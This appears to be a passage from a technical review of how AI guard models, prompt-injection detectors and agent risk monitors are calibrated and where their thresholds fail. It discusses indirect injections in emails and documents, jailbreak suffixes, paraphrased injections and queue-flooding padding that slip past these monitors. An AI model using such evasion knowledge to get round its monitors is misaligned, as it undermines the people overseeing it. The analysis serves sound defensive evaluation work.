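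The static score did much worse than random at the top of the withheld queue, finding about 4 high-risk calls. Its low weight for email may be one reason, because an injected instruction can do harm through an ordinary outgoing message. Zhang and colleagues describe a case in which content from an outside email influenced an outgoing message. The static baselines and the contextual score alone would have allowed the call, but fusion escalated it. Zhang and colleagues also replayed a version of IPIGuard, a defence designed for indirect prompt injection, on the withheld set. Its AUPRC was 0.364, exactly the chance level.

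Fusion's lead over the contextual scorer is much less convincing, because it ranked only one more high-risk call in the top 45. Fusion also gives 55% of its weight to the static score, which ranked withheld calls no better than chance. Averaging in a poor score can improve a ranking, for example by separating calls that the other score leaves close together, but it makes a small gain more doubtful.

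### Whether better retrieval costs calibration

Zhang and colleagues argue that fusion improves retrieval but worsens calibration. In their main results, fusion raises AUPRC by 0.010 and ECE by 0.061 on the familiar set. On the withheld family, it raises AUPRC by more, 0.034, but ECE by only 0.009. Their appendix repeats the comparison while testing other ways to construct the risk target, and its figures for the withheld family differ from the main results even for the default target.

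| Measure on the withheld family | Contextual, main | Fusion, main | Contextual, appendix | Fusion, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUPRC | 0.405 | 0.439 | 0.443 | 0.449 |
| High-risk calls in the top 45 | 24 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| ECE | 0.289 | 0.298 | 0.331 | 0.098 |
| Weighted absolute error | 0.380 | 0.395 | 0.375 | 0.382 |

In the appendix, fusion is much better calibrated than the contextual scorer by ECE, and it no longer makes the extra high-risk call. The familiar set shows the same reversal, with an ECE of 0.081 for fusion and 0.244 for the contextual scorer. Both sets of results use fusion weights of 0.55 and 0.45. Their cut-offs differ, but cut-offs don't affect a score's ECE, so the scores themselves must differ.

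The contextual scorer has the lower weighted absolute error in both, so fusion's scores seem to be slightly further from their targets on average. Even this depends on how the target is built. If the heuristic gets half the weight instead of 35%, fusion has the smaller error on the withheld family, 0.360 against 0.367.

In a sweep over fusion weights on the validation data, giving the contextual score more weight tended to improve retrieval and worsen calibration, which is some independent support for the trade-off. However, two of the policies that Zhang and colleagues examined more closely give the contextual score weights of 0.45 and 0.65, and their AUPRC is the same to four decimal places. The trade-off may be real for some weights, but the results on the withheld family do not establish it.

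STARS also can't show that a new family ruined good calibration, because calibration was already poor on familiar cases. The contextual scorer's ECE rose from 0.216 on familiar cases to 0.289 on withheld ones. Over the same two sets, the ECE of a scorer that always outputs zero rises by more, from 0.321 to 0.438, because the average target is higher. Most of the contextual scorer's error probably comes from the scale of its scores, which rarely exceed 0.32, while calls that deserve blocking have targets around 0.94. A recalibration map fitted on familiar cases could have stretched the scores. Without that step, the withheld family can't test whether good calibration carries over.

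### Two threshold rules with the same ranking

The two policies with identical AUPRC show how much the cut-offs matter. Zhang and colleagues searched 2,940 combinations of weights and cut-offs on the validation data. They selected one policy for ranking and calibration and another for the quality of its allow, escalate and block decisions, then ran both on the withheld family.

| | Selected for ranking and calibration | Selected for decisions |
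|---|---|---|
| Weight on the contextual score | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Escalates from | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Blocks from | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| AUPRC | 0.449 | 0.449 |
| ECE | 0.098 | 0.174 |
| Malicious calls caught | 16% | 52% |
| Legitimate calls wrongly blocked | 0% | 34% |
| Task completion | 89% | 51% |

The first policy immediately allows a call that scores 0.5, while the second blocks it. Many calls evidently score in this middle range, so task completion drops from 89% to 51% even though the ranking measures are the same. The exact match is surprising, since a change of weights would normally reorder at least some calls. On the familiar set, task completion was 92% under the first policy and 73% under the second.

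Neither policy works well, since the first catches only 16% of malicious calls and leaves 11% of legitimate tasks unfinished, while the second catches 52% and leaves 49% unfinished. Moving the cut-offs mostly trades missed attacks for interrupted work, because the score barely separates malicious calls from legitimate ones. Better calibration would make it easier to choose a cut-off but would not improve this trade-off.

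Under the policy's default settings, which escalate calls scoring 0.10 or higher, fusion flagged 326 of the 450 withheld calls, while the contextual scorer flagged 50. An operator who knew only that fusion had the higher AUPRC could not have predicted that it would flag more than six times as many calls.

### NEXUS and its calibration on familiar templates

Two other agent risk scorers have much lower published calibration errors than STARS, but their developers measured them on different data. *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that examines an agent's whole plan before any tool runs. The monitor applies nine fixed rules and searches the tools' arguments for things like passwords and sensitive file paths. It also computes a risk score using logistic regression on nine features of the plan, including its length, the number of network steps and whether any step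 is irreversible. Platt scaling reduced the score's ECE from 0.085 to 0.013.

The test set for that figure has 128 synthetic plans, made from the same templates as the training plans. It covers nine categories, from safe plans to destructive actions and misuse of privileges, all of which were also in the training data. The result therefore shows that Platt scaling works when new plans closely resemble the training plans.

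Even on these plans, the published figures are inconsistent. With a cut-off of 0.70, the score alone caught 39 of the 103 unsafe plans. The other 64 must have scored below 0.70, so each adds at least 0.3² = 0.09 to the sum of squared errors. Together they add at least 5.76, so the Brier score must be at least 5.76/128 = 0.045, but Hossain and colleagues report 0.041. Perhaps the figures come from different versions of the scorer, which the team retrained after dropping a redundant feature.

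NEXUS relies on the score less than its emphasis on calibration suggests. Two critical rule violations block a plan regardless of the score. With exactly one critical violation, NEXUS blocks the plan if the score is at least 0.75 and otherwise asks the user to confirm. If no rule fires, it asks the user to confirm when the score is at least 0.70. On the synthetic plans, the score correctly turned 35 requests for confirmation into blocks, but it did not increase the number of unsafe plans flagged beyond what the rules alone caught. A new attack that triggers no rule would be a harder test, because the score would be the only safeguard.

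The researchers also tested NEXUS on indirect prompt injection, but they measured only its decisions, not the calibration of its score. In one test, NEXUS stopped all 100 attacks and allowed all 100 harmless controls, and its rules alone did the same. The attacks were written in five styles, ranging from polite requests to false claims of authority, but they led to the same kinds of unsafe tool call, and NEXUS examines the call instead of the injected text. This design is sensible for attacks that end in an obviously dangerous action.

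NEXUS hardly distinguishes harmful plans from harmless ones that look similar. AgentHarm, a public benchmark, pairs harmful tasks with benign ones that often use the same tools. NEXUS flagged about 70% of the harmful tasks and 68% of the benign ones.

### CT0 and the choice of cut-off

*CT0* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) presents a four-billion-parameter security model with two modes. The fast mode returns a probability without writing text, and the slow mode writes an explanation and a verdict. A cascade combines them, sending only uncertain cases to the slow mode.

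Mayoral-Vilches tested the cascade for agent risk on R-Judge, a public set of agent interactions that people labelled safe or risky. The model's direct answer about risk was useless at a cut-off of 0.5, because it flagged 17 of 125 risky records and 20 of 111 safe ones. A logistic regression that combined this answer with the answers to three narrower questions raised AUROC from 0.57 to 0.85. The regression used 100 labelled R-Judge records, plus another 233 to set its threshold and the range of scores to escalate.

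| Mode, on 236 other R-Judge records | Risky records flagged | Safe records flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, with the regression | 102 of 125 | 38 of 111 | 73.7% |
| Slow | 91 of 125 | 20 of 111 | 77.4% |
| Cascade | 103 of 125 | 35 of 111 | 75.4% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on risky records and accuracy on safe ones. The cascade sent only 22 records to the slow mode, so its decisions are nearly the same as the fast mode's. The difference between the cascade and the slow mode is too small to be statistically clear on this sample. All the labelled records come from the same benchmark, so the test shows that a few hundred examples can make the fast mode useful on similar cases, but it doesn't test a withheld attack family.

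Mayoral-Vilches also measured CT0's headline ECE of 0.052 outside R-Judge, on a separate set of 656 decisions. Temperature scaling had reduced it from 0.126. On 600 chatbot responses that the model had to classify as refusals or non-refusals, its ECE was 0.118. There is no ECE for the agent-risk cascade.

The fast mode's test on injected instructions is more relevant to new attack families. It measured whether the fast mode could detect tool-returned content that tried to override the user's task. The test used 165 attacks and 70 harmless controls, half of which quoted malicious instructions as historical examples. Mayoral-Vilches set the cut-off at 0.5 in advance and did not tune it on these attacks. The fast mode ranked attacks above controls almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.998, but flagged only 21 attacks at that cut-off. An operator who took 0.5 to mean an even chance of attack and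 used it as the cut-off would have missed 87% of them. The fast mode flagged 46 attacks at a cut-off of 0.3 and 88 at 0.2, with no false alarms at any of the three cut-offs.

A larger model in the same series (30 billion parameters) ranked the same attacks slightly worse, with an AUROC of 0.969. But it flagged 145 of the 165 at the same preset cut-off, also with no false alarms. Anyone choosing between the two models by AUROC would have picked the one that missed far more attacks at that cut-off.

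A guard that catches more attacks can leave users worse off if it interrupts their work. On 32 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that runs agents with simulated tools, using the smaller model's fast mode as a guard reduced successful attacks from 16 to 4 out of 64. It also reduced the number of tasks the agent completed when no attack was present from 23 to 13. With the slow mode as the guard, 2 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 22 tasks.

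## What released guard models' probabilities mean on unfamiliar attacks

Most operators download a guard model, a classifier already trained to label prompts or chatbot responses as safe or unsafe, rather than train their own risk scorer. They often know little about the model's training data. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, for example, describes the data behind the Prompt Guard 2 detectors only as "a large corpus of attacks".

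An outsider can't tell whether a released guard was trained on the attack family used to test it. Good results may therefore come from attacks the guard saw in training, and bad results may have a cause other than novelty. Kisielewicz and colleagues could compare ModernBERT's results on path traversal when its training data included that family and when it didn't, but nobody outside the developer can do this for a released guard. Tests of released guards still measure the performance an operator gets from the product as shipped.

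### Confidence under jailbreaks

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guards from 2023 and 2024 on 12 benchmarks. These guards are language models that write a verdict, so the researchers took each model's scores for the two verdict words, such as "safe" and "unsafe", and rescaled them to sum to 1. Their ECE compares a guard's confidence in its chosen label with how often that label was correct.

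Among the six guards that classify prompts, average ECE ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the original Llama Guard. Both made most of their predictions with confidence above 90%. ECE also varied widely between benchmarks. WildGuard's was 4.4% on one set of prompts and 33.8% on another.

The researchers also tested the guards on harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark that automated methods had rewritten as jailbreak prompts to get past a chatbot's safeguards. The table compares ECE on these jailbreaks with ECE on unmodified HarmBench requests. The last two columns give the ECE on the jailbreaks after two attempts to correct the calibration.

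| Guard | Plain requests | Jailbreaks | Jailbreaks, temperature scaling | Jailbreaks, contextual calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 68.1% | 69.3% | 65.6% | 58.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 30.3% | 59.6% | 57.6% | 35.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8.8% | 46.2% | 44.5% | 36.3% |
| Aegis Defensive | 50.5% | 40.4% | 40.8% | 54.5% |
| Aegis Permissive | 59.4% | 54.4% | 51.9% | 52.5% |
| WildGuard | 6.3% | 34.9% | 34.3% | 26.2% |

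Three guards did much worse on jailbreaks, including the two that had looked best on plain requests. The other three were already poor and changed less. The plain set contains only attacks, so its ECE mostly reflects how often a guard confidently classified an attack as safe.

Overconfidence can't account for most of WildGuard's 34.9% ECE on jailbreaks, though the result is often read as a sign of it. WildGuard's F1 was 92.8%, which means that at most 13.4% of its predictions were wrong, whatever the mix of attacks and harmless prompts. Overconfidence can add no more to ECE than this share, because the average confidence in any bin exceeds the accuracy by at most the bin's error rate. At least 21 of the 35 points must therefore come from predictions that were right more often than their confidence implied, unless the two published figures describe different predictions.

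The guards were better calibrated when they judged the chatbot's responses to the jailbreaks. ECE was lower for all six guards, at between 12% and 31%. Liu and colleagues suspect that jailbreaks change prompts more than they change responses. This is plausible, because an attacker can disguise a request but usually wants a readable answer.

### Why contextual calibration seemed to help

Temperature scaling hardly improved calibration on the jailbreaks. The researchers fitted it on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that contains no jailbreaks. An operator without examples of the new attacks would also have to fit it on other prompts.

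Contextual calibration needs no labelled data. The researchers gave each guard a blank prompt and took its probabilities for "safe" and "unsafe" as a measure of its built-in bias. On later prompts, they divided each verdict's probability by the same verdict's probability on the blank prompt. This multiplies the odds of "unsafe" for every prompt by the same number, the odds of "safe" on the blank prompt. It therefore adds a constant to the log-odds, as a prevalence correction does.

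WildGuard assigned the blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so contextual calibration multiplied its odds of "unsafe" by 199. This reduced its ECE from 6.3% to 0.1% on the plain HarmBench requests, all of which are attacks. On ToxicChat, where 87% of the prompts are harmless, the same correction raised its ECE from 19.8% to 39.0%. Aegis Defensive assigned the blank prompt only a 29.4% probability of being safe, so the correction moved its scores toward "safe", and its ECE on jailbreaks got worse. The apparent improvement on jailbreaks comes largely from raising a guard's probability of "unsafe" on every prompt, which improves calibration wherever most test cases are attacks.

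### Calibration of later guards

The guards in that study are now mostly of historical interest. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, compared 13 guards, including their own LLaDA-Guard. LLaDA-Guard hides some of the words in a text and measures how well a language model can fill them in, once with the text labelled "unsafe" and once with it labelled "safe". It uses the difference between the two log-likelihoods as the log-odds of "unsafe", rather than predicting a verdict word. This conversion assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common, so an operator would still need to correct for how common unsafe texts actually are.

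The table averages results over seven benchmarks. The last row shows what a scorer would get by giving every case a probability of 0.5.

| Guard | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.088 | 0.085 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.095 | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.48 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 0.118 | 0.108 | 0.35 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.127 | 0.127 | 1.69 |
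| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.138 | 0.113 | 0.48 |
| Always 0.5 | depends on the mix | 0.250 | 0.69 |

Llama Guard 4's ECE is unremarkable, but its log loss is more than twice what it would get by always answering 0.5, so it must have given some true labels probabilities very close to zero. Qwen3Guard 8B had the best average AUPRC of the 13 guards but a worse ECE than most of them.

LLaDA-Guard has the best average on all three measures, though its lead over Llama Guard 3 in ECE is small and it had the lowest ECE on only one of the seven benchmarks. It isn't clear that its unusual method is responsible. Lek and colleagues ran the same trained model as an ordinary verdict predictor and found that it detected unsafe text less well, but they report only AUPRC and F1 for that version, not ECE. By default, the method also scores each text six times, while an ordinary guard needs one pass, and the extra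 computation matters for a fast tier that has to read every request.

These results don't measure calibration on a withheld attack family. The benchmarks are "held-out" in the sense that LLaDA-Guard was trained on two other datasets, which also covered unsafe prompts and responses. The developers of the other guard models may have trained on some of the seven benchmarks.

Published calibration errors differ even for the same guard on the same benchmark. On ToxicChat, Liu and colleagues measured an expected calibration error of 19.8% for WildGuard and 14.5% for Llama Guard 3, while Lek and colleagues measured 8.0% and 7.7%. The two teams may have used different instructions, bins or versions of the data. An operator who reads the probabilities differently from both teams can't rely on either set of figures.

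### Training for consistent scores across paraphrases

A guard's score can also change when only the wording does. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) give the example of a guard that gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41. They used a language model to paraphrase chatbot responses, then trained six guards to give all paraphrases of a response the same score, without needing labels for the responses.

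The training lowered ECE by up to 40%, and accuracy on a separate benchmark rose for five of the six guards. Results were mixed on paraphrases in styles absent from training, such as legalese and pirate talk. For all six guards, fewer of the responses confidently labeled unsafe had a paraphrase labeled safe, but for three of them, label changes became more common among responses confidently labeled safe.

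Pinneri and Louizos also argue that calibration improves consistency, because temperature scaling reduced label changes among ShieldGemma's ambiguous responses from 50% to 3%. But scaling can't move a score across 0.5, so every response and paraphrase keeps its label. The rate can fall only because scaling changes which responses count as ambiguous.

Consistent scores should help with an attack that rewords a known one. But the study included no attacks, and new attack families often differ from known ones in method as well as wording.

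### Detectors tuned on direct injections

Biswas tested three released prompt injection detectors: ProtectAI-v2 and the 86-million and 22-million-parameter versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. For each detector, Biswas set a threshold that 1% of 399 harmless prompts scored above, then applied the same threshold to other kinds of attacks.

The direct injections are stand-alone prompts. The indirect ones are instructions at the end of an email or a table. The "harmful" instructions insert scams or misinformation, while the "hijack" instructions tell the model to change its output, for instance to reply in emoji, a cipher or another language. Biswas also tested Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model, as a judge. Its score was the probability it gave to "Yes" when prompted to say whether a text contained an injection. Each cell below gives the share of attacks missed, then the AUROC.

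| Detector | Direct | Indirect, harmful | Indirect, hijack | False alarms on harmless documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 55%, 0.882 | 65%, 0.444 | 69%, 0.424 | 39.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 53%, 0.942 | 22%, 0.894 | 69%, 0.625 | 14.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 84%, 0.777 | 90%, 0.694 | 97%, 0.585 | 2.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 31%, 0.960 | 47%, 0.929 | 81%, 0.909 | 0.1% |

All three released detectors missed more than half of the direct injections, so unfamiliar attacks are only part of the problem. ProtectAI-v2 has an AUROC below 0.5 on indirect injections, meaning it usually scored harmless documents higher than attacks. Resetting its threshold to flag 1% of harmless documents would raise its miss rate to 98% or more. The three detectors missed between 1% and 14% of ordinary jailbreak prompts, which were probably in their training data.

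Some of the detectors may not have been built to catch the attacks in the hijack group. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* describes the Prompt Guard 2 models as focusing on "explicit, known attack patterns", and an instruction to reply in French is not malicious in itself. It becomes an injection because it sits in a document that the user asked the model to summarise. A detector that receives only the text, with no indication of who wrote which part, has little evidence that the instruction is an injection.

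Still, when Biswas asked two small Qwen models to summarise the documents, they followed 41% and 43% of the injected instructions. ProtectAI-v2 had missed 64% of the instructions that the larger Qwen model followed, and the larger Prompt Guard model had missed 60%.

### What severity and attack-only error measure

Biswas's main result is that the detectors miss attacks "with near-certainty". Severity, the average of 1 − p over the missed attacks, was between 0.99 and 1.00 wherever there were enough misses to calculate it.

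Most of this result follows from the low thresholds, which lie between 0.004 and 0.028. An attack counts as missed only if it scores below the threshold, so for the larger Prompt Guard, with a threshold of 0.004, severity can't be lower than 0.996. Biswas acknowledges this floor but replies that missed attacks had average scores two to thirty times lower than the threshold. However, scores spread evenly between zero and 0.004 would average 0.002, giving a severity of 0.998, the value reported for this detector on hijacks. Near-zero scores on missed attacks would be more informative with a threshold of 0.5, because missed attacks could then score anywhere up to 0.5.

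The attack-only calibration error has a different flaw, which is that it can be high even for a perfectly calibrated scorer. Biswas's main example is the larger Prompt Guard on harmful indirect injections, with a pooled ECE of 0.062 and an attack-only error of 0.907. In that test, 60 of the 838 cases (7.2%) are attacks. A scorer that gave every case a probability of 0.072 would be perfectly calibrated, but its attack-only error would be 0.928, higher than Prompt Guard's. A scorer that gave every case a probability of 1 would be useless, but its attack-only error would be zero. When attacks are this rare, a calibrated scorer can get a low attack-only error only by separating attacks from harmless cases almost perfectly.

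The pooled figure is no more reassuring, since a detector that scored every case zero would have a pooled ECE of 0.072. On the hijacks, both Prompt Guards had a pooled ECE of 0.159, only slightly below the 0.162 that an always-zero detector would have. Biswas's m/N bound explains why these values look harmless, but they are little evidence in Prompt Guard's favour.

The attack-only error is still useful as a plain average because it doesn't depend on a threshold. The larger Prompt Guard's error of 0.997 on hijacks means that it gave the 150 attacks an average score of 0.003. An operator who escalated only uncertain cases, say those scoring between 0.2 and 0.8, would dismiss nearly all of these attacks without review.

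### A judge that ranks well but misses 80% of hijacks

The language-model judge comes closest to the pattern in which a scorer still ranks most attacks above harmless inputs but its threshold no longer works. Its AUROC on hijacks was still 0.909, but it missed 80.5% of them at the threshold set on direct prompts. That threshold was stricter than intended on this traffic, because it flagged only 0.1% of harmless documents instead of 1%.

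Biswas calls this a pure calibration failure, which a better threshold would fix, but the judge's AUROC of 0.909 alone doesn't establish that. A judge could have that AUROC and still catch no further hijacks until it flags about 11% of harmless documents. Biswas reports miss rates at reset thresholds for the released detectors but not for the judge. Resetting the judge's threshold would certainly catch many more hijacks if it were allowed to flag a large share of harmless documents, but it might not if the limit were 1%.

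### Harmful wording or injected instructions

Biswas varied the wording and setting of an instruction separately to find out what the released detectors respond to. Some instructions had harmful wording, and others were hijacks that sounded harmless. Each appeared once alone and once inside a document. The table gives average scores.

| Detector | Hijack, alone | Hijack, in a document | Harmful, alone | Harmful, in a document |
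|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 0.523 | 0.070 | 0.226 | 0.086 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0.056 | 0.012 |

An instruction to reply in emoji is an ordinary request on its own, so a detector of indirect injection should score it higher when it appears inside someone else's document. ProtectAI-v2 scored it lower there. The larger Prompt Guard responded mainly to harmful wording and scored hijacks near zero in both settings.

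Documents are longer than bare instructions, so Biswas also surrounded the hijacks with 600 characters of either natural text or meaningless padding. ProtectAI-v2's average score was 0.007 with the natural text and 0.600 with the padding. Ordinary surrounding prose therefore lowers the score, and length doesn't explain the drop. Biswas did not plan this experiment in advance and used only one source of documents. Still, the experiment is better evidence about the cause than the miss rates, because the instruction stays the same while the text around it changes.

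When an automated paraphraser rewrote injections as ordinary prose, the larger Prompt Guard model missed 99% of them, up from 59%, but the rewritten attacks also worked less often.

### Public prompts and newly written ones

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Young recorded only the guards' verdicts, not their probabilities, so the study can't show whether the guards still scored the attacks they missed above harmless prompts.

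The two sets also differ in their share of harmless prompts, which make up 500 of the 1,300 public prompts but only 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard that calls nearly everything safe will therefore be less accurate on the new set even if it detects attacks equally well in both. Young's totals for attacks and harmless prompts let readers calculate the share of attacks each guard caught, within a range that depends on how it classified the ten harmless new prompts.

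| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Attacks caught, public | Attacks caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 83–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard's drop in accuracy reflects worse detection, since it caught about 90% of the public attacks but only about a third of the new ones. Llama Guard 3 8B caught roughly a fifth of the attacks in both sets, so its 26-point drop in accuracy comes almost entirely from the new set's smaller share of harmless prompts.

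Young suggests that the guards may have been trained on the public prompts, many of which had circulated since 2022 or 2023. The results fit this explanation fairly well, because the largest drops in detection were among the guards that did best on public attacks. If the new prompts were just harder, Llama Guard 3 should have caught fewer of them too, though it caught so few public attacks that its detection rate could not have fallen much.

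The new prompts are also ambiguous in ways that the public ones are not. One of Young's examples asks which household chemicals should never be mixed, and another asks for a refund after the deadline because a grandmother has died. The first belongs to a group of ten borderline prompts in which nearly all the recorded errors were failures to refuse, so allowing such a question usually counted as an error. Young's annotators agreed closely on the labels, but a guard trained to detect violence or malware may be following its own policy when it allows a refund request.

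Contamination is also hard to separate from ordinary learning. A guard may have memorised public prompts, or it may have learned the general style of role-play jailbreaks, which would help it against new prompts in that style. Testing on Young's new prompts can't show which happened, because most use business, research or customer-service framings and so differ from the public jailbreaks in style as well as age.

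## Fixed thresholds and escalation rules on changed traffic

A threshold keeps the review queue at its planned size only while harmless traffic scores as it did when the operator set the threshold. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) measures how changes in harmless traffic affect jailbreak detectors that use a chatbot's internal signals, with tests on four open language models and 12 jailbreak families.

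The detector MTK compares a prompt's internal representation at each layer with 800 stored harmless prompts and 800 stored harmful ones. It gives a high score when the pattern of nearest neighbours is unusual for a harmless prompt. GradSafe uses the model's gradients, HiddenDetect uses its hidden states, and a linear probe uses its activations. For comparison, the researchers added a perplexity filter, which measures how improbable the text is. They also trained the probe on MTK's stored harmful prompts, which come from collections of harmful requests rather than from the 12 jailbreak families.

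### Thresholds set on curated prompts

The researchers set each threshold so that 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, scored above it. They then applied the thresholds to harmless prompts that real users had typed to a chatbot. MTK flagged 11.6% of these with Llama-3 and 27.2% with Mistral, and the other two models fell in between. At ten million requests a day, flagging 27.2% instead of 5% would add about 2.2 million daily reviews.

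The table gives results for Llama-2, with detection averaged over the 12 families. For the last column, the researchers reset each threshold on about 1,000 prompts from real users, again aiming for a 5% false alarm rate.

| Detector | False alarms on real users' prompts, curated threshold | Attacks detected, curated threshold | Attacks detected, reset threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 96.5% | 57.0% |
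| Linear probe | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 77.5% | 69.7% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 62.0% | 48.8% |
| Perplexity | 16.2% | 34.3% | 25.2% |

MTK has the highest detection rate with the curated threshold but only the third highest after the reset. Much of its apparent lead came from flagging nearly a quarter of harmless prompts.

This is partly because 300 of MTK's stored harmless prompts also come from Dolly, so new Dolly prompts score unusually low and pull the threshold down. This overlap can't be the whole explanation, because GradSafe and the perplexity filter don't use Dolly and still exceeded 5% on all four models. The small sample isn't the cause either, because MTK raised fewer false alarms when the researchers set its threshold on equally small samples of real users' prompts than when they set it on Dolly.

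### High AUROC with 11% detection

With the reset threshold, MTK flagged 5.4% of harmless test prompts on Llama-2, close to its budget. Its detection rate then ranged from 3% for attacks translated into Zulu to 96% for jailbreaks collected from the internet. For SAA, a family that adds an optimised string of characters to the end of a fixed template, MTK's AUROC was 0.942, but it detected only 11.4% of the attacks.

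These two figures are compatible because AUROC is the share of harmless prompts that an attack outscores on average. At 0.942, 5.8% of harmless prompts outscore the average attack, so it scores just below a threshold that flags about 5% of them. The published SAA prompts all make the same underlying request and differ mainly in the final string, and most of their scores lie very close together, so most fall below that threshold. If the scores were widely spread, many would still be above it. Lowering the threshold until it flags 7.6% of harmless prompts puts it below the whole cluster and raises detection to 100%. On the test set, this adds 11 false alarms among 500 harmless prompts and 443 detections among 500 attacks.

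An operator can't count on a small increase in the budget to help, though, because only examples of the new family would show where its scores lie. If those scores are clustered, the random choice of calibration prompts can also move the threshold above or below the cluster.

To check whether the result depended on using a single request, the researchers applied the SAA templates and strings to 850 different harmful requests. On Llama-2, MTK detected 11% of these, and 94% after they removed the final strings. The strings therefore hide the requests from MTK, but some of the strings may no longer work as jailbreaks because the researchers did not optimise them again for the new requests.

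A stricter false-alarm limit of 1% widened the gap between ranking and detection. No internal-signal detector caught more than 42% of attacks on average at that limit. On Llama-3, MTK had an average AUROC of 0.962 but caught 17%. The perplexity filter did poorly on most families, but even at 1% it caught every SAA attack on three of the four models, because the optimised strings are such improbable text.

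### Adding examples of a missed family

One remedy for a missed attack family is to give the detector examples of it. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's stored harmful prompts with SAA-like prompts that were not in the test. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful prompts. They reset the threshold to 5% each time and averaged the results over three versions of the stored set.

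| Model | SAA detected, control | SAA detected, SAA-like examples | Other families detected, control | Other families detected, SAA-like examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0% | 71% | 56% | 56% |
| Llama-3 | 0% | 100% | 79% | 73% |
| Mistral | 36% | 32% | 42% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 1% | 100% | 56% | 49% |

With the new examples, MTK went from missing nearly every SAA attack to catching all of them on Llama-3 and Vicuna, but lost six or seven points on the other 11 families. On Llama-2, it improved on SAA without losing ground on the other families. On Mistral, the new examples didn't help with SAA and ruined detection of nearly everything else.

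Changing the stored prompts can alter every score, including those of the harmless prompts that determine the threshold. Attacks that scored just above the threshold can then fall below it. Even randomly redrawing the stored prompts made Mistral's SAA detection range from 0% to 100% on the same test prompts. A team that adds a new attack to its detector therefore has to retest the older families.

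### Harmless requests that fill the queue

An attacker can also change the harmless traffic on purpose. Kisielewicz and colleagues tested this on web requests, with thresholds that escalate about 5% of ordinary harmless traffic. After they padded harmless requests with about 3,000 characters of meaningless parameters, Clef escalated 97% of them and Jev 43%. A slow tier that can examine ten requests a second can handle the escalations from about 200 ordinary requests a second. About ten padded requests a second would use all of that capacity if Clef decides what to escalate, and about 23 would if Jev does.

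None of these requests contains an attack, so there is little reason for a firewall to block them. Blocking every request at least that long would also block 7% of the real requests in the recording. The n-gram model and the Core Rule Set escalated at most 5% of the padded requests, so they would be harder to flood this way. But padding also hid attacks from the n-gram model, cutting the share it escalated from 58% to 15%.

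### Escalating 92% of cases to miss 1% of attacks

A system can decide the confident cases automatically and escalate the uncertain ones, instead of escalating the highest scores. *From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested this rule on 47,611 prompt-injection cases from four benchmarks. The fast tier was Jev or one of Meta's two Prompt Guard 2 models. The slow tier was OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a language-model judge that stated a probability of attack for each case. The table shows how each scorer did alone.

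| Scorer | AUROC | Attacks missed at a 0.5 cut-off | False alarms at 0.5 | ECE | Average score of missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.871 | 65% | 5% | 0.541 | 0.163 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.757 | 93% | 10% | 0.821 | 0.011 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M, temperature scaling | 0.757 | 93% | 10% | 0.571 | 0.287 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0.714 | 91% | 14% | 0.801 | 0.017 |
| Language-model judge | 0.897 | 17% | 13% | 0.221 | 0.059 |

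Prompt Guard's misses were the most confident, with average scores below 0.02. Temperature scaling raised those scores and lowered the calibration error, but it can't move a score across 0.5. About 89% of the cases that the larger Prompt Guard scored below 0.5 were attacks, so no temperature could have brought its ECE below about 0.36.

With any of the three fast tiers, the system had to escalate between 91.9% and 92.6% of cases to miss at most 1% of attacks. Lan and colleagues calculated these figures using the test labels, so an operator could not have chosen the cut-offs in advance. With Jev as the fast tier, the average case took 3.9 seconds, the same as sending every case to the judge.

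The figure is partly explained by the high share of attacks in the test, which is 88.2%. A fast tier that escalated every attack and no harmless cases would still send 88% of this test to review. Attacks are rare in real traffic, so they would take up very little of the review queue there.

However, lower prevalence alone would not reduce escalations to a manageable level. At its 1% point, the system with Jev decided only about 3,550 cases automatically, but the test contains 5,630 harmless cases, so at least 2,080 of them (37%) must have gone to review. The same cut-offs would escalate at least 37% of traffic made up entirely of similar harmless prompts.

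### How the reviewer limits escalation

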